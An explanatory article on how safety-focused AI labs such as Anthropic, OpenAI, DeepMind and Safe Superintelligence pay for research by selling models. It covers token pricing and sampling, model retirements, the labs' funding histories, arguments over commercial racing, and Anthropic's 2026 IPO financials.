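# How safety-focused AI labs turn research models into commercial products

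## What a research lab sells, and why it differs from ordinary software

A frontier AI lab trains the most capable AI models of its day. Several of these labs were founded by people who thought advanced AI could do enormous harm and wanted to study it and make it safe. That research takes a great deal of computing power, and the labs now pay for much of it by selling the models. Customers buy the use of an unusual kind of program. Nobody wrote it line by line, it can answer the same question in two different ways, and its maker will probably withdraw it within a year or two.

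### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text by calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and everything the model can do depends on their values.

Training sets those values. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an immense quantity of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A pretrained model can continue a document but is poor at answering questions or following instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. People rank alternative answers, and the algorithm adjusts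 the model to favour the kind they preferred. For mathematics and code, a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. Developers alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

Inference means running the trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training did, but the lab has to repeat that work for every answer it sells. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, which makes them better at hard problems and more expensive to run.

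The unit here is the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, according to the company's *Glossary*. Rare words break into more tokens than common ones. Anthropic's introductory lesson *tokens and embeddings* gives the example of a 100-character web address, which uses more tokens than a sentence of the same length.

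A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token is chosen partly by chance. As the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds that token to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next one. Suppose a model summarising an unpaid bill has written "The payment is" and gives "overdue" a probability of 0.8 and "late" a probability of 0.2. Four runs in five would continue with "overdue" and one in five with "late", and the rest of the summary would build on whichever word was drawn.

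Small chances of divergence add up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a probability of 99% at each of 300 steps, the model would choose it at every step in only about one run in twenty. Most of the other runs might well mean the same thing in slightly different words. Such small differences are harmless in a summary, but they can matter a lot in an account number.

Developers can adjust how random a model's output is with a setting called temperature. In the standard method, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens a split of 0.8 to 0.2 to about 0.94 to 0.06, and a temperature of 2 flattens it to about 0.67 to 0.33. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but Anthropic warns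 that identical requests can still produce different outputs. Anthropic's customers can no longer set the temperature, because the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that includes the setting. The company advises customers to steer the model through the wording of their requests instead, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

### One request and its bill

A customer's software sends requests to a lab's model through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on servers that the lab or a cloud company runs. The customer receives the model's output but never its weights.

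Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives an example in which a customer's program sends a request that names a model, Claude Opus 5.5, and limits the answer to 1,024 tokens. The request also includes a greeting, the model's reply, and a new question asking for a description of large language models. The program has to resend the earlier messages because the API does not keep them by default. Software then splits the text into tokens, and the model generates its answer one token at a time until it finishes or reaches the limit. Separate models, called safeguard classifiers, look for dangerous requests or answers.

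The program gets back the text of the answer, a code for why the model stopped, and two counts: 30 input tokens and 309 output tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the question cost $0.00012 and the answer $0.00618, about six tenths of a cent in total. The customer can count the input tokens in advance but could not have known the total, because the length of the answer varies, as its content does. The ceiling guaranteed only that the answer would cost no more than about two cents.

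The model's name in the request refers to a snapshot, a fixed version that customers can keep requesting until the lab retires it. Anthropic stopped putting dates in these names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but each name still refers to a single set of weights, and an updated model gets a new name, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and the model's configuration fixed, but not the surrounding systems, such as the safeguard classifiers and sampling software. It acknowledges that changes to those systems occasionally alter a model's behaviour slightly.

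Few people write such a request themselves. Most use a model inside a finished product such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built by combining several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some products go further and include an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The result of each step goes back to the model as new input, so token use adds up. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 70 cents, more than a hundred times as much as the single question above.

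### Why such a model is hard to sell

A tool that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the supplier, date and amount due in a company's accounts can be built in two ways. In the conventional version, programmers write rules, such as finding the word "Total", reading the number beside it, and flagging the invoice if the items do not add up. A newer version sends each invoice to a language model and asks for the same fields. One sample PDF in Anthropic's documentation comes to 2,188 input tokens, which cost roughly a cent on Claude Opus 5.5. The newer version also handles layouts that no programmer foresaw, which is why a company might want it. But its seller has three problems that the seller of the conventional version mostly does not. The seller can learn what the model does only by testing it, the output varies, and the underlying model will be out of date in months.

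The conventional tool's specification sets out which formats it handles and what it does with each. If the tool reads 4/3 as April 3 when the supplier meant March 4, an engineer can find the rule responsible and correct it. The model has no such rule because it learned to read dates from examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of such models as poorly understood. The engineer can reword the request, but must run new tests to find out whether the change worked and whether it broke something else. Ordinary software also has many bugs, and nobody tests a large program completely, but its makers can compare what it does with what they meant it to do, step by step.

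Labs consequently describe their models by test results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, gives a score of 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. A conventional accounting package would not normally be advertised with such a figure, but here it is a selling point because the previous version scored 31.4%. Buyers cannot tell from either score how well the model will handle their own invoices, because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice. The safety report calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

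Variation in a model's output makes it harder to test. A conventional tool returns the same amount each time it is given the same file, so one correct result is enough to show that it handles that file. A model that reads a smudged invoice correctly today may misread it tomorrow. If it gets 99.5% of invoices right and a company processes 10,000 a month, about 50 will be wrong, and running the batch again may produce a partly different 50, which makes the cause harder to trace. Anthropic offers a partial fix, a feature that guarantees the format of an answer, so the amount always arrives in the right field as a number, though the number may still be wrong. A buyer who wants to know how far to trust the tool has to measure how often it succeeds over many runs.

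The model also changes often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Older snapshots stay available for a while, but not for long compared with accounting software. Anthropic retired the Claude Opus 4.1 snapshot dated August 5, 2025 on August 5, 2026. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and sometimes gives no more than that. On November 23, 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

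Conventional invoice software that runs on the customer's own computers keeps working after its vendor stops supporting it. A vendor can switch off online software, but updates normally leave its existing functions unchanged. A new model, however, may handle every invoice a little differently. If a company spent a month establishing that its tool was right 99.5% of the time, that result applies only to the model version it tested, and the company has to repeat the work for the next one.

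The replacement is usually better and often cheaper. Anthropic charges $8 for a million input tokens on Fable 5.2 and $40 for a million output tokens, a fifth less than on Fable 5.1. But token prices aren't always directly comparable across generations, because the way text is divided into tokens can change. Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a new method, which the Fable models also use. According to Anthropic, the same text takes roughly 30% more tokens on the Fable models than on models before Opus 4.7.

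### Which labs are safety-focused

All of this applies to any company that sells a frontier model, but a safety-focused lab also has a declared reason to be careful about selling it. Here, a lab counts as safety-focused if the purpose its founders announced had to do with making advanced AI safe. Outsiders can't easily verify a lab's intentions, but they can check how far it has bound itself to that purpose. They can see whether it has published a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. They can also see whether its legal form obliges it to weigh anything besides its shareholders' returns.

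Having a safety framework does little to distinguish a lab, since 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic's legal form is less common. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors decide how much weight each gets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this arrangement could lead some investors to value the stock lower.

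Anthropic best fits the description of a safety-focused lab. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with a group of colleagues to found it and has attributed the split to concerns over AI safety, according to Contrary Research, an investor-run research site. Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It is now a for-profit business under a nonprofit foundation, and it also publishes a safety framework. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Alphabet and has no public-benefit structure of its own. It publishes a safety framework too, but it fits the description more loosely than the others because its founders' first aim was to build general AI, with safety as a concern alongside. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief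 scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in 2024, has the narrowest purpose of the four. It announced that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product.

The label is disputed, even for Anthropic. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's filing plays down both the danger of the technology and the company's own willingness to pay real costs for safety, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", as reported in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

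## How research labs came to depend on revenue

None of these four labs started with a product. OpenAI relied on donations, DeepMind on investors and then on Google, and Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence on investors who knew there would be nothing to sell for some time. All but Safe Superintelligence now make models that customers pay for, so comparing it with the other three can help show whether they needed to sell products.

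### OpenAI's move from donations to investors

Donors pledged $1 billion when OpenAI opened in December 2015. By the company's later count, they gave a little over $130 million. The founders wanted the nonprofit to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But its researchers kept finding that the most impressive systems were the ones trained with the most computing power, and donations could not pay for much of it.

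In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had set up a company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and was controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). It moved most of its roughly 100 staff to the new company. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers, and hiring and keeping talented people, whom it could now offer a stake similar to shares in a startup.

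The new company was "capped-profit", meaning that investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first round of investors was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) compared this to the return on an early stake in a very good startup, though not a spectacular one. A cap that high would make no difference until the company had succeeded on an extraordinary scale, so until then its investors had the usual reasons to want profits.

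OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

In October 2019, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the lab would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion a year raised by United Way, the largest privately funded nonprofit. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* puts the lab's 2019 estimate on the order of $10 billion, more than two years of United Way's fundraising. Microsoft had supplied the first $1 billion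 in July. Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019) describes this as a striking turn for a lab that began as a stand against control of the technology by giant corporations.

In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would develop new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return for investors only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. It changed course 15 months later, in June 2020, when it opened a test version of an API to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. OpenAI said that sales would help pay for research and that most businesses could not run such a large model themselves. It also argued that selling access was safer than publishing the model's weights, because a lab that keeps the weights on its own servers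 can cut off customers who misuse the model.

ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" meant to collect users' feedback. A million people signed up within five days. By February 2023 OpenAI was selling a $20 monthly subscription, and Microsoft had agreed to invest much more, reportedly $10 billion.

Later investors wanted OpenAI to drop its unusual structure. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, an analysis of the company's 2025 proposals, cites reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim their money if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. The analysis puts the sum at $26.6 billion plus interest. In May 2025 OpenAI settled on a compromise that kept the nonprofit in control but removed the caps on profits. Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant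 AGI effort". In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of them.

The foundation gave up a good deal in that exchange, at least on OpenAI's earlier assumptions. In 2019 the company expected that, if it succeeded, it would earn orders of magnitude more than it owed its investors and staff, and the nonprofit would have received all of the surplus. The foundation's 26% stake gains value sooner, but it entitles the foundation to only about a quarter of the company's value, however large that becomes.

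### Anthropic's delayed start

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm InterCapital, lists Dario Amodei as OpenAI's former vice president of research and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, as OpenAI's former vice president of safety and policy. Investors put in $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, before the company had a product to sell.

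Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The company says it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it worried that a release would speed up competition between labs. In March 2023 it opened Claude to businesses, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

Delaying Claude clearly hurt Anthropic commercially, since OpenAI had the chatbot market almost to itself that winter. The benefit is less clear, because a few months later another lab's product started the competition that Anthropic had hoped not to start. An earlier Claude might have started it sooner, and the extra months may have been useful to safety researchers, but nobody can measure that.

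Anthropic then concentrated on business customers. Axios largely attributed the company's lead over its American rivals in June 2026 to this focus. The company also expanded its staff to 1,097 employees in 2025, nearly six times as many as in 2022, according to Contrary Research. In May 2024 it hired its first chief financial officer, made Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger its head of product, and brought in Jan Leike to lead a new safety team. It appointed its first chief commercial officer in 2025.

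### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind had a rich owner for most of its history. It started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. For years it published research on games, neuroscience and biology while Google covered its losses. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Its first model with major practical use was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's breakthrough came in 2020, six years after the takeover, and DeepMind released the predictions for free.

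Google's ownership let DeepMind do frontier research for about nine years without finding customers of its own, but Google could change the terms. DeepMind's leaders reportedly spent years negotiating for more independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Google also had a search business to defend and needed a competitive model. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and had the combined unit build Gemini. The first Gemini models came out that December.

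### Safe Superintelligence, still without a product

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement. In 2024, some months after he and other directors tried to remove Altman, he set up a lab with nearly the opposite plan. Safe Superintelligence calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it intends to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without first selling weaker models. It says its business model insulates safety work from "short-term commercial pressures".

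Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion from investors in September 2024, according to its *Updates* (2025), and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, announced a "substantial" investment and access to its newest hardware, which together would increase the lab's compute tenfold. Until then, the lab had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The two companies did not disclose the amount of the investment, but FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts it at $5 billion and the lab's total funding at about $8 billion.

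Safe Superintelligence had that money and roughly 50 employees, but had released no model, product or paper by November 25, 2026. One of its investors, Gavin Baker, had predicted a first model in August, but none appeared. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 3% chance that the lab will release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance that the public will have seen nothing from it by the end of 2028.

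Sutskever has become less attached to the lab's original plan of going straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He said in its favour that companies in the market join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. But he also said that the work might take too long, and that people need to see powerful AI working because they cannot grasp what it is like from essays. He placed more weight than before on releasing AI gradually and ahead of time, and said that even going straight to superintelligence would end in a gradual release.

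Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, failures came to light and engineers fixed them, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. This is a good argument for releasing models but a weaker one for selling them, because the public could find ChatGPT's faults for two months before anyone paid for it. The argument also depends on the failures being small enough to learn from, which people who fear superintelligence doubt.

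### The argument for selling

The labs' reasons for selling, put together, make an argument with four premises:

1. Research on making advanced AI safe needs the most capable models, because some dangers do not appear in weaker ones.
2. Building those models takes vast amounts of compute.
3. Paying for that much compute takes revenue from customers.
4. A lab that sells one of the leading models can move the whole industry towards safer practices.

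If all four are true, a lab that worries about AI should build frontier models and sell them. The claims about money would give it a reason to sell only enough to fund its research. If it also hoped to influence industry practices, it would have a reason to lead the market even if a donor paid all its bills.

### Whether safety research needs its own frontier model

Researchers can study a frontier model without owning one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for every frontier company to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun to do so. If that became normal, a research group could examine the most capable models without buying any chips. A critic could fairly ask why the world needs another frontier developer rather than more outside evaluators.

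Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how carefully the builders train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. An inspector can report a dangerous tendency but cannot train the next model differently. Outsiders also need the companies' consent to get access, unless a law requires it. So the premise is fairly strong for research on how to train models safely, because someone has to do the training. It is much weaker for testing models or studying how they work inside, which outsiders could do well if the labs gave them access.

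Sutskever is a well-informed sceptic of the compute premise. He told Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in AI, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. A lab can therefore test a new idea cheaply. But he granted that more compute helps a great deal in building the best system, and eight months later his own lab arranged for ten times as much. New methods may well come from small experiments, but a lab that wants to know whether its safety method works on a frontier-sized model still has to pay for such a model or borrow one.

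### Whether the money has to come from customers

Safe Superintelligence and the early DeepMind are counterexamples to the claim that labs need revenue to pay for compute. Sutskever also argued to Patel that selling products leaves less for research than it seems to, because a commercial lab spends much of its compute on inference for customers, needs engineers and salespeople, and has its researchers spend time on product features.

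In a hypothetical case, one lab has $3 billion, all for research, and a competitor has $20 billion, nearly seven times as much. If the competitor spends $12 billion on inference and $4 billion on engineering and sales, it has $4 billion left for research, a third more than the first lab. Patel countered with public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, excluding inference. That annual spending exceeded all the money Safe Superintelligence had raised.

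Sutskever's arithmetic also leaves out what customers pay for the inference they use. If they pay more than it costs, serving them adds to the research budget, so the whole cost of inference shouldn't be subtracted from the lab's funds. His argument works only if a lab sells at a loss or spends investors' money on capacity before the customers arrive. Whether labs do that depends on their accounts and has changed over time.

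Investors also cannot replace customers permanently, because they expect a return. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that some of Safe Superintelligence's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The report is thinly sourced and repeated the August launch rumour that came to nothing, but such pressure would be unsurprising after investments of $8 billion. Asked how the lab would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". A famous enough founder can put off selling for years, but nobody has yet shown that a lab can reach the frontier and stay there without customers or a parent company that has them.

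### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei's case for leading the market is the most developed version of the argument about industry practices. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can copy safety techniques once a lab publishes them, and public risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry. His most concrete example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar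 effect.

Amodei concedes "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company can influence the others more, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record vindicates the approach.

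There is some evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by 2025 a dozen companies had frontier safety frameworks, though governments had also been asking for them, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Amodei adds that the White House has since advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. These measures are fairly easy to copy, because a company can publish a policy or admit a few inspectors without falling behind. Getting competitors to delay a profitable model is a harder test, and none followed when Anthropic held Claude back in 2022.

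### The objection that sales fund the race

Critics of commercial labs say that competition spreads haste at least as well as good practice, and the events after ChatGPT support them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT as a free preview prompted Google to reorganise its AI research around a product and weakened Anthropic's reason for holding back its own model. In little more than a year, three labs founded partly out of concern for safety were competing to sell chatbots. Revenue and new investment then paid for larger models, which put more pressure on each lab to keep up.

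In 2019, OpenAI said a race would make it hard to put safety first. To avoid one, it said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, but no such merger has happened.

The usual reply is that other labs would continue without the careful one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used this reasoning in 2026 when the company dropped a unilateral commitment to hold back. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, he said such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may be right about any single company. But every lab can reason this way, and if they all act on it, the race continues even though none of them wanted it. This reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the "Race to the Top", because it describes a leading lab adjusting to its competitors.

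Amodei partly accepts this. He rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. But he now says the field must slow down, and he proposes laws that would require audits and risk assessments and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such laws would bind every company at once, so no single lab would have to give up its lead. He is in effect admitting that setting an example and market pressure are not enough, which is probably the best-supported position in this dispute.

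### The objection that sales create dependants

Stopping is difficult for a lab with customers, even if nobody involved is reckless, because people would lose something. Businesses have built the lab's model into their work, employees hold shares, and investors have paid for growth that has not happened yet.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so, and the agreements that investors and staff had signed stated that the mission came first. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, at a time when many expected to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman was back in five days. Globes describes the quarrel as one between Sutskever's caution and Altman's commercial ambitions, but the participants have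 given different accounts, and many employees may simply have thought that the board was wrong. Whatever the cause, the board could not enforce its decision once so many people stood to lose by it.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He has more basis for this promise than most chief executives, since Anthropic once kept a finished model off the market. But that was in 2022, when the company had no paying customers.

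## How computing costs, sales and short model lives fit together

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year it began selling Claude. It grew to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. But MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports an operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) in only one of the seven quarters to September 2026. A lab commits to paying for computing power long before it knows how much revenue it will bring in, and each model has only a few months to earn that revenue.

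### From reserved chips to a replaced model

A lab's first financial commitment to a model is a contract for computing power, sometimes signed years before the model exists. Data centres take a long time to build, and Anthropic pays much less for capacity it books for several years than for capacity rented at short notice. A lab that books too little may not be able to get more. Anthropic has at times wanted more than cloud companies were willing to supply, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). So the company has to guess in 2026 how many people in 2029 will want to use a model that nobody has designed yet.

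The lab uses some of this capacity to train a model, which earns nothing until it goes on sale. Inference for customers then uses some of it too. Most customers pay for what they use, and this consumption-based pricing brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The rest came from subscriptions.

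When a successor comes out, customers move to it. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old were bringing in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in October 2026. This shows how quickly customers switch, but it doesn't measure how much new models add to sales, because many of their users were probably already paying for an older Claude model and would have kept doing so for a while. Customers can also switch to a competitor's model. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, because users disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

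These stages overlap. While one model is on sale, the lab is training the next and signing contracts for the computing power that later ones will need. This makes the accounts hard to interpret. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model, which earns $2.5 billion in six months after subtracting the cost of serving customers. In the same six months, the lab spends $3 billion training the successor. The first model has earned two and a half times its training cost, but the accounts for the period show a loss of $500 million. The loss does no harm if the successor also earns two and a half times its training cost, but the lab is in trouble if the successor sells no better than the first model. The accounts would look the same in both cases until the successor went on sale.

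### Serving customers and developing models

Cost of revenue is the accounting cost of serving paying customers, excluding the development of future models. For the first half of 2026, Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue at $2.4 billion and its computing and infrastructure costs for research at $9.7 billion. The research figure must include other expenses, probably researchers' pay, because it exceeds the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months, which was $8.95 billion.

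The total still gives a rough idea of where the computing power went. Even if the whole $2.4 billion cost of revenue was for compute, the other $6.5 billion, nearly three quarters of the total, went to uses other than serving paying customers, such as training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Sutskever's argument that commercial labs spend much of their compute on customers therefore doesn't fit Anthropic very well in this period. Customers paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them, so selling to them left far more money for research than it used up.

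Anthropic's profit margin for the same six months can look excellent or poor, depending on which costs one subtracts:

- Subtracting only cost of revenue leaves 85% of revenue. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, uses the same figure.
- Subtracting all compute and infrastructure leaves 45%.
- Subtracting all operating expenses leaves a loss of about 4%, or $693 million. These expenses include $3.15 billion for staff and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships.

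The 85% figure is the right one for judging whether an additional customer is worth serving, but it is a poor guide to whether the business can support itself, because a lab that stopped developing models would soon have little to sell. The figure also depends on how a company classifies its costs. If a lab counts the computing power used by people on free plans as marketing, for example, its margin goes up although its total costs are the same.

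About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense, even though it uses no cash and has little to do with selling Claude. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to Franzen, partly because of when customers paid and when bills were due.

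### A profit and then a loss

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on November 2, 2026, in the first amendment to its share filing. The table compares them with the previous two quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter, and the second-quarter compute figure is based on the ratio of revenue to compute for that quarter from Sacra, a research firm.

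| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing costs in the second quarter, but in the third quarter revenue grew by 47% and computing costs by nearly 80%. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company gave two main reasons for its third-quarter operating loss. It had bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It had also recorded a $2.0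 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

The donation charge was more than three times the loss, so without it Anthropic would have reported a profit. But the expensive computing power matters more for the future. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes charitable charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of short-term compute.

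Anthropic plans to replace this short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in its own dedicated infrastructure. That should raise its margin as long as demand holds up. But it would lose the main advantage of short-term capacity, the ability to stop paying for it fairly soon if customers leave.

### Six months to repay a model

A simple example shows what short model lives mean for a lab. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train, an invented figure, and has six months on sale before a successor replaces it. Serving customers takes 15% of revenue, about the share in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, so 85% is left to repay the training. The monthly revenue it needs is:

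training cost ÷ (months on sale × share of revenue left after serving costs)

This works out at $3 billion ÷ (6 × 0.85), or about $588 million a month, which would only cover the cost of training. The lab also has to pay its salespeople, its managers and the researchers whose experiments failed, so the real target would be higher.

Now suppose the lab delays the release by three months, perhaps because a safety test found something worrying. If a competitor's next model still comes out on schedule and takes the customers, the lab has three months to sell its model instead of six. It now needs about $1.18 billion a month in sales, twice as much as before. If customers spend only the planned $588 million a month, the lab recovers half of the training cost and is $1.5 billion short. During the delay, it also has to pay about $88 million a month for the computing power it reserved to serve customers,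 though its researchers could use it.

That is close to the worst case, because it assumes the lab earns nothing while it waits. Most labs already have a model on sale. If the old model keeps bringing in $400 million a month during the delay, the lab loses only the difference in revenue between the two models, $188 million a month. Over three months, that is about $480 million after serving costs, less than a third of the worst case. A lab whose current model is still competitive loses much less from a delay than one that has fallen behind. The cost is also lower if the successor comes out three months late, since the delayed model then gets its full six months on sale.

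If models no more than six months old brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue throughout the third quarter, they earned about $4.5 billion a month. A delay that reduced that by a tenth would lose the company about $450 million a month. Managers can estimate the revenue lost to every extra month of testing, but they usually have no such estimate for the harm that the testing might prevent.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

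In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Other published totals are much lower, mainly because they cover different items and dates. In October, Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also gave $750 billion, based on an earlier draft of the filing, but his total included up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation.

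Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, pointed out that Anthropic's first public filing, on October 26, left its total commitments blank. Readers had to add up the individual deals, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. The total in the amended filing includes leases that have not started and deals that Anthropic signed after the end of September. The commitments were still growing, and the one to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

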